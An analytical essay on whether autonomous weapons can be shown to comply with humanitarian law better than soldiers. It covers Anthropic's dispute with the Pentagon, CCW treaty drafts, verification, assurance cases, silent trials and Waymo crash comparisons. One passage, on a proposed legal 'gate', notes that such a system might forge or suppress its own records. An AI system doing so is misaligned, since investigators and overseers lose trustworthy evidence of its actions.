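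On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures challenged in her court, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate risk designation under another law while it considered the case. These interim rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

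Amodei's judgement deserves some weight, because the company had studied the model's failures closely and was risking a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational tests also lends his view some support, since it deferred covering generative AI until test procedures matured. But Amodei's statement gave no error rates, so outsiders had to trust him, and a company may also refuse such work to protect its reputation. The limit also didn't cover decision support, and the military kept using Claude within Maven in Iran.

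OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order, published a different kind of limit. Its clause bars using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends heavily on rules the Pentagon itself writes, such as Directive 3000.09.

### What the experts drafted

International talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement. The table compares the group's December 2025 draft with its July 2026 draft, as the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes it.

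| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | States should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations | Testing in realistic and variable environments, with adequately predictable and reliable selection of targets |
| Records | No duty to keep logs, but states must have internal ways to investigate and report incidents | Requirements of traceability and explainability |
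| Human control | States should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Human judgement and control, with specific measures for achieving them |

The July wording on traceability comes closest to a duty to keep the records an investigator would need. But in these provisions, neither version gives anyone outside the state a right to see the test results or the records. The December draft only encourages states to exchange information about how they conduct legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, relays complaints that the draft only recommended reviews and tests, although AI systems are updated continuously. Stop Killer Robots also warned against relying on simulations.

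The ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but wanted it to also ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target, but it becomes a civilian object again once they get off, and a weapon launched an hour earlier may not detect the change. A tank's status doesn't change in this way, so the limit would make mistakes less likely. It would also make compliance easier to test, because testers can agree on what a tank is.

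In September the group adopted a weaker report. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls it "significantly watered down". *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, reports that phrases on human control and protection had disappeared. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

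By the last day, "must" had replaced the December draft's "should" in the paragraph on legal reviews. The change may have little effect. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, said that each state would conduct the reviews under its own existing obligations. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

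### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The next decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. Nine abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

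The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how states weakened it during the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three terms, and by half past three the states had settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

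The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to look elsewhere. A treaty made outside the CCW could be stricter, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out of it.

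States disagree about how to regulate AI weapons as well as whether they are desirable. Austria wants a negotiated protocol, while Türkiye accepted the experts' report but opposes using it as a step towards binding rules. Britain and China both want the work to continue by consensus within the CCW. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia made a version of Arkin's argument, saying that autonomous weapons have big advantages for compliance with IHL. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Russia may be right about the weapons' potential, but it offered other states no way to check its claim.

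### Counting missiles and inspecting software

Arms control between rivals has worked best for things that inspectors can count. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Each missile had an identifying number, and the two sides agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. Missile silos also take a long time to build, whereas new software can be sent to many weapons overnight.

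As Gubrud and Altmann noted, a software update can make a remotely controlled drone autonomous without changing its appearance. The experts' September definition makes such a change harder to police, because it depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. Inspectors could check the hardware, since a drone without a suitable computer can't run recognition software. But these computers are small and cheap, and drones also need them to navigate when the enemy jams satellite signals.

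Suppose a state declares 10,000 remotely controlled drones and secretly installs an autonomous mode on 200 (2%) of them. Inspectors pick 100 at random. If they always recognise the hidden mode, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one such drone (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If they recognise it only one time in ten, because it is hidden among millions of lines of code, the chance falls to about 18%. If the state removes the mode before the inspection and reinstalls it afterwards, the chance is zero.

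A more thorough inspection would also expose secrets. An inspector with a copy of the recognition software could search it for weaknesses, as an enemy with a captured copy could, and the training pictures might reveal what the state's satellites can see. An inspector who counts warheads learns much less about how to defeat them. States therefore have a legitimate reason to refuse the access needed to verify their claims, and others cannot tell from a refusal whether a state is cheating.

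Allies have more reason to trust one another, but they also keep secrets from each other. In 2009 American officials said no partner country would get the source code for the F-35 fighter, not even Britain, which had committed about $2 billion to the jet's development. An ally that has joined Additional Protocol I must still review an AI weapon it buys, and the seller's assurance isn't enough for a proper review.

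The buyer doesn't necessarily need the code, however. It could bring its own pictures of ambulances, tractors and tanks, run them through the weapon's software on the seller's premises and take home only the scores. The seller could limit the number of pictures so that the buyer couldn't find every weakness. A hash of the tested software would let the buyer check that the same version was delivered. The buyer would also need the right to repeat the test with each update, which is easier to obtain before signing the contract.

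Rivals are unlikely to allow even that. They could more easily agree on limits that can be observed from outside, such as keeping autonomous weapons out of a particular strait or away from cities, or on sealed records that a state opens only after a disputed attack. Without such an agreement, much of what an army learns about its enemy's software comes from wreckage, as with the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators who recover a working memory chip may be able to tell whether the drone could choose its own target, but they can't tell from one wreck how often drones of that type choose the wrong target. The next drone may also carry different software.

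## What evidence would justify a claim of better compliance

Engineers who have to show that a train or an aircraft is safe usually write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists aerospace, railways, cars and healthcare among the fields that use assurance cases. Engineers split one main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. Under the international standard cited in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), an assurance case also states its assumptions, which critics can then challenge. That paper distinguishes the manufacturer's claim about the system's intended use from the operator's claim about its actual use.

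For a weapon, the main claim would be that it complies with IHL in a particular use at least as well as the people it replaces. Two imaginary weapons show how hard this claim is to support. One is a warship gun that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order, much as Phalanx does. The other is a small drone that flies over a city, picks out enemy fighters and kills them.

### Stating the task

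In *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016), Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army officer, wants whoever orders an autonomous weapon to write a "task and purpose" for it, including any limits on its use, before lawyers review it. Military orders already give units a task and purpose. For example, a commander might tell soldiers to breach an obstacle so that others can advance.

These limits can matter more than the software. Neither a landmine nor Phalanx can tell a soldier from a civilian, yet many states have banned anti-personnel mines and few object to Phalanx. Corn argues that this is because anyone may step on a mine, while hardly anything except a missile flies low and fast towards a warship at sea.

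The navy could therefore restrict its gun to open water and to objects that approach at an altitude below 100 metres and a speed above 200 metres a second. Iran Air Flight 655 was about 4,000 metres up when the *Vincennes* shot it down, so it would have been far outside these limits. But the *Vincennes* used long-range missiles, which a case for the gun would not cover. Mistakes can happen within the limits too. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

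The city drone has no such protection, because civilians and fighters use the same streets. Trabucco and Heller suggest letting a machine attack only categories that are targetable without question. The army might restrict the drone to attacking people who are firing at its troops. A claim of better compliance would be easier to defend for that group than for "enemy fighters", but the drone would be less useful, since most fighters in a city are not shooting most of the time. A camera overhead also may not show whom a man with a rifle is shooting at, and he could be a shopkeeper driving off looters.

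### A fair comparison with people

After each trial of the gun, testers know whether the object was a missile. For the drone, lawyers must judge whether it complied with the law, and even experts give very different answers on proportionality.

Trabucco and Heller would make the scoring more precise by listing the separate judgements each rule requires and measuring how well people and machines make each one. Their example is a group of women cutting grass with sickles where the enemy has attacked before. To avoid an unlawful attack, a soldier or a machine has to recognise that the women's clothes are not uniforms, that they wear no fighters' emblem, that they are cutting grass and not digging a position, and that they are not holding rifles.

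American soldiers in Afghanistan mistook women gathering grass for armed men. The soldiers expected an attack because of earlier ones nearby. They took the women's sickles for guns and assumed the figures were men because they weren't wearing headscarves. The women were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one person and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old.

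Scoring each of the four judgements separately shows where an actor goes wrong, but high scores can be misleading. Software that gets each judgement right 95% of the time will get all four right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴) if its errors are independent.

Testers must also decide what information the soldiers in the comparison get. If the soldiers watch the drone's footage in a quiet room, both sides have the same information, and the test shows which judges it better. But the army is replacing soldiers on patrol, who are frightened and tired but can also shout a question or walk closer. A fair case needs both this test and one against soldiers on patrol. The drone could do better than the soldiers in the first test and worse in the second, because a patrol can learn things that a camera above the street would not show.

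A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so a sailor who had to identify it and approve each shot from the gun would often be too late. But if testers counted only wrongful shots, such as those at airliners, a sailor who never fired would have a perfect record even if the ship sank. Testers also have to count the missiles that get through, and compare wrongful shots between people and software that protect the ship equally well. The same applies to drones, because a manufacturer could otherwise win the comparison with one that hardly ever attacks.

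### Deciding without firing

The testers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the unit that wants the weapon. This is a problem because most weapons reviewers work for the government buying the weapon. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) calls for test scenarios that include the factors the law depends on, and for better information about civilians in a war zone. For the gun, independent testers could fly target drones at an old hull. For the city drone, they can hire actors and build streets, but staged scenes will leave a lot out.

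A silent trial comes closer to real use. The software receives live data and records what it would attack, but it is not connected to a weapon. Soldiers still make the actual decisions, so testers can compare the software's choices with theirs on the same scenes, case by case.

Suppose soldiers and software judge the same 1,000 independent scenes with known answers, so neither can do better by getting easier scenes. Both are right on 960 scenes and both are wrong on 10. Only the soldiers are wrong on 22, and only the software is wrong on 8. The error rates are 3.2% for the soldiers and 1.8% for the software, but the comparison depends on the 30 scenes where only one was wrong. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur about 1.6% of the time.

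A navy could run such a trial on dozens of ships for a year. Airliners broadcast their identity, and a crew soon learns whether a missile was coming, so investigators could establish whether almost any given decision to fire was correct. In peacetime the software would meet few or no real missiles, so the navy would still need tests against the target drones to show that the software can hit missiles.

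A silent trial over a city has the great advantage that the software's mistakes hurt nobody. But if the software would have attacked 60 people whom the soldiers let pass, somebody has to find out who they were, and most of them will have disappeared into the streets. A second drone might follow a man home to his children, but that wouldn't show he was a civilian, because fighters have children too. The trial also can't show how the enemy will respond, because fighters won't change how they dress or carry weapons to deceive a drone that has never attacked anyone.

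### Evidence from real attacks

Once a weapon is in service, a claim of better compliance needs sealed logs as evidence. A gun's logs remain after it fires, but a drone that explodes on its target must transmit its logs first. If jamming blocks the transmission, evidence will be scarcest for the strikes with the least supervision.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would connect limits, logs and withdrawal. The armed forces would enter each AI system in a register, with the name of an accountable officer and a code for the version that passed legal review. Planners would write each mission plan both as an ordinary order and as rules that a computer can apply. Before every action, a gate in the machine would check these rules and allow the action, block it or refer it to a named officer. Some kinds of attack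 could require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer. If the machine lost its radio link, its authority would remain limited to the time, area and target types set in the plan. An unauthorised change to the software could cancel that authority.

The proposal, dated November 2026, illustrates this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. It leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and does not yet report simulation results. Such a gate would suit the ship's gun, whose limits are numerical, but for the city drone it would have to rely on the drone's own label for each person. The gate could also reject intelligence whose origin fails a check, but the target record in Minab would probably have passed, because it was outdated but came from the official database. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a gate might forge or suppress its own records. Investigators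 would therefore still need a second source.

Investigators would also need to examine a random sample of attacks, including those that nobody has complained about. A ship's gun is fired in combat so rarely that a navy can investigate every case. But in a city held by the enemy, investigators may be unable to reach the site of an attack, and sampling only the sites they can reach would leave out the least documented deaths.

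The army could also use the sample to set a rule for withdrawing the drones. Suppose it claims that at most 1% of the drones' attacks are unlawful, and investigators examine 300 at random. At a 1% rate, they would expect to find three violations, and would find eight or more only about 1% of the time. The army could therefore commit in advance to grounding every drone if investigators find eight violations. If the true rate were 4%, this rule would ground the drones about 91% of the time. But if the 300 were a tenth of all attacks, the drones would already have carried out about 120 unlawful attacks, so the army should begin with few attacks and check the results often.

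| Part of the case | Ship's gun | City drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task and limits | Passes in open water, fails near a busy airport or harbour | Fails for "enemy fighters", might pass for a much narrower task |
| Scoring standard | Passes | Passes for obvious cases only |
| Human comparison group | Passes if testers also count missed missiles | Possible, but needs tests on film and on patrol |
| Independent tests | Passes | Partial, because staged scenes leave out too much |
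| Silent trial | Passes for false alarms | Partial, because nobody can identify many of the people |
| Sealed logs | Passes | Fails if jamming blocks the record |
| Random sample of attacks | Passes, since a navy can investigate all of them | Fails where investigators have no access |
| Published error rates | A navy could publish peacetime false alarms | Fails without the sample |
| Withdrawal rule | Passes, with the gun switched to manual control after any unexplained shot | Fails without the sample |

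Both weapons are hypothetical, so these are judgements about what their users could show. A real navy that skipped the silent trial could not justify a claim of better compliance for its gun either. Some of the drone's failures could also be remedied later. An army that controlled the city after the battle could investigate a proper sample, though too late to protect the people who were there during the fighting.

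### What the driverless-car studies had

The nearest measured comparison between people and machines comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compared the two across eleven types of crash, using 56.7 million miles of driverless travel. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and found a similar pattern in the mix of crashes across all driverless operators. By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries, or 82% fewer, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable streets.

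Researchers outside Waymo have reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police.

The researchers spent most of their effort making the two records comparable. People fail to report about half of their crashes, while the companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that did not belong, such as those in which a person was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes that remained across all the companies. Counting all 736 would have made the machines' total more than four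 times as large. An analyst who compared a fully logged weapon with soldiers' patrol reports would similarly overcount the weapon's incidents relative to the soldiers'.

The result also depends on what researchers count. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries. The two figures cover different periods and use different human benchmarks, so both may be right.

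| What made the car comparison possible | What war offers |
|---|---|
| Known mileage for people and for Waymo | No count of the times soldiers fired or held fire |
| Police reports, and estimates of how many crashes they miss | Patchy reports, and no reliable estimate of what they miss |
| A regulator that requires crash reports and can investigate them | Armies that mostly investigate themselves |
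| Injuries that a doctor or police officer can confirm | Violations that depend on what the attacker knew |
| Human benchmarks adjusted to the streets the cars use | Machines and soldiers that often get different missions |
| Other drivers who rarely want a collision | An enemy who studies the machine and tries to fool it |

Even the car studies measure harm rather than compliance with traffic law. Their crash counts include collisions that were another driver's fault and leave out violations that hurt nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal whether or not a child is in the road. Similarly, a drone with a low rate of civilian deaths could still routinely break the rule on precautions.

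### Whether matching soldiers is enough

Corn describes soldiers as autonomous weapons, since they reason for themselves and no training can guarantee what they will do. Armies accept this risk because training continues after a recruit joins a unit, where a commander drills the soldiers, sets an example and punishes misconduct. An autonomous weapon is more like a replacement soldier who goes into battle straight from basic training, though even that soldier starts to learn the unit's standards on the first day. Nearly all the work of securing a weapon's obedience has to happen before delivery.

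For this reason Corn demands more confidence in the weapon than in a soldier. He also argues that dangerous flaws in a person can stay hidden until it is too late, as with Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who murdered 16 Afghan villagers in 2012. He says experts can examine software and debug it to a degree of certainty that is impossible with people. That was a reasonable hope in 2016, but engineers can't correct a neural network that way, and the real advantage of machines over people is that engineers can test them repeatedly.

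Corn would also extend command responsibility to the officials who buy and approve such weapons, since they have more influence over how the weapons behave than the commander who launches them. The officials would then have a personal reason to insist on good evidence.

Yet Corn writes that there is no reason to demand more from the weapon than from a soldier when it weighs civilian harm in close combat. The two positions are compatible if the higher bar applies to the strength of the evidence and not to the error rate. Suppose soldiers are known to attack unlawfully in 2% of cases. A machine that makes 15 errors in 1,000 independent trials looks better, at 1.5%, but the testers can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about 2.3%, so they have not yet shown that it matches the soldiers. With ten errors, the limit falls to about 1.7%, which is enough to show that it does.

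Others want a lower error rate as well. Streetsblog NYC's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects that human drivers set too low a standard for safety. By the same reasoning, if soldiers often break the law, a weapon that breaks it equally often is hardly an achievement. The reply is that choosing soldiers with an error rate of 2% over a machine with a rate of 1.5% means accepting five more unlawful attacks in every thousand.

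That reply is strong when the rates are well measured and the machine replaces soldiers one for one. It is weaker for a large fleet, because one undiscovered fault can affect every copy on the same day, and because victims of a machine's error may find nobody to hold responsible. A sensible rule would allow a small trial at equal error rates but require a clear improvement before the army buys thousands.

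The law also requires more than evidence that machines and soldiers comply equally well. Trabucco and Heller conclude that a state with autonomous weapons must choose between them and soldiers according to which is likely to do less harm to civilians, because the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon. If machines are likely to do less harm in open country and soldiers less in towns, the army has to use each where it is less harmful, as far as that is feasible.

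### A soldier with the same software

That duty covers every available method, including having a soldier use the machine's software as an adviser. If a trial found that soldiers alone err in 2% of cases, the machine alone in 1.5%, and soldiers with the software in 1%, a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its drone makes a quarter fewer errors than soldiers. But an army that chose the drone would err more often than if it gave its soldiers the same software.

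A soldier who approves software's proposals all day could comply less well than either the software alone or an unaided soldier. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes that when people only supervise a partly automated car, monotony wears down their attention and many trust the technology too much. Testers therefore need to test the software, unaided soldiers and assisted soldiers separately, because they can't work out the third result from the other two.

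Software assistance changes little for the ship's gun, because nobody can usefully review a proposal in a few seconds. The captain instead decides when to switch the gun to automatic. When a drone is jammed over a city, no software-assisted soldier is available at the moment of attack. The alternative may then be to hold fire, which violates no law, so an army is wrong to compare the drone with a soldier who could not have been there.

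For a decision about what to buy, the relevant comparison is with the best alternative the army could actually use. Defenders of the simpler test could object that armies change their equipment constantly, so assisted soldiers don't provide a stable baseline, and that the claim was only about the people being replaced. That objection is fair when the claim is historical.

### Secrets and public claims

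The car studies suggest that a public claim of better compliance could be justified even if armies hide their software and test images, which they have good reasons to do. IIHS needed only crash reports and mileage, not Waymo's code, to calculate a crash rate. The other companies did not disclose their driverless mileage, so nobody can say how often their cars crash per mile.

The military equivalent would be the number of attacks, the number investigators picked at random to examine, and the number they found unlawful. Publishing these figures after a few months' delay would reveal little about how to defeat the weapon. Figures for particular conditions are more sensitive, since an enemy who learned that the error rate triples in fog would wait for fog. A parliamentary committee or a trusted ally could see those figures under secrecy rules.

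The public would then have to trust both the committee and whoever investigated the attacks. Waymo reports to a regulator that can take action over inconsistent crash reports, and it publishes its mileage voluntarily because it wants passengers and permits. Few armies face comparable pressure. Secrecy therefore limits who has grounds to believe a claim of better compliance, though it does not defeat every such claim. If only a ministry has seen the evidence, it may be justified in using the weapon, but it has given the public no reason to agree that the weapon complies better than soldiers do.

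### Fewer errors per attack and more attacks

An assurance case of this kind addresses the error rate, but more frequent attacks can cancel the benefit of a lower rate. If the share of attacks that are unlawful falls from *r*₁ to *r*₂, the number of unlawful attacks falls only if total attacks grow by a factor smaller than *r*₁/*r*₂. For example, a machine that lowers the rate from 2% to 1.5% reduces the number of unlawful attacks only if total attacks increase by less than a third.

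Waymo argues for judging its cars by rates, since a growing fleet will have more crashes even if each mile becomes safer. Rates work for taxis partly because many of the trips replace ones a person would have driven. They also suit the ship's gun, because the enemy decides how many missiles to launch and a better gun does not create more occasions to fire. But the attacker decides how often to use the city drone. If an attack no longer risks a soldier's life or takes up an analyst's afternoon, commanders may order attacks they would once have thought not worth the trouble.

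Lawful attacks also add to the total number of civilian deaths. The proportionality rule applies to each attack, not to a whole war, so a campaign of 10,000 strikes can kill ten times as many civilians as one of 1,000 even if every strike is lawful.

Supporters of these weapons can answer that extra attacks may shorten a war or replace shelling that would have killed far more people. Either could be true, and probably has been true of precise weapons in general in some wars. But both claims are about whole campaigns, so a test of individual decisions can't support them. A ministry that relies on either claim should publish how many attacks the machine replaced, how many it added, and the civilian deaths from each. It could also set a weekly maximum number of attacks in the operating limits and require a new review before anyone raises it.
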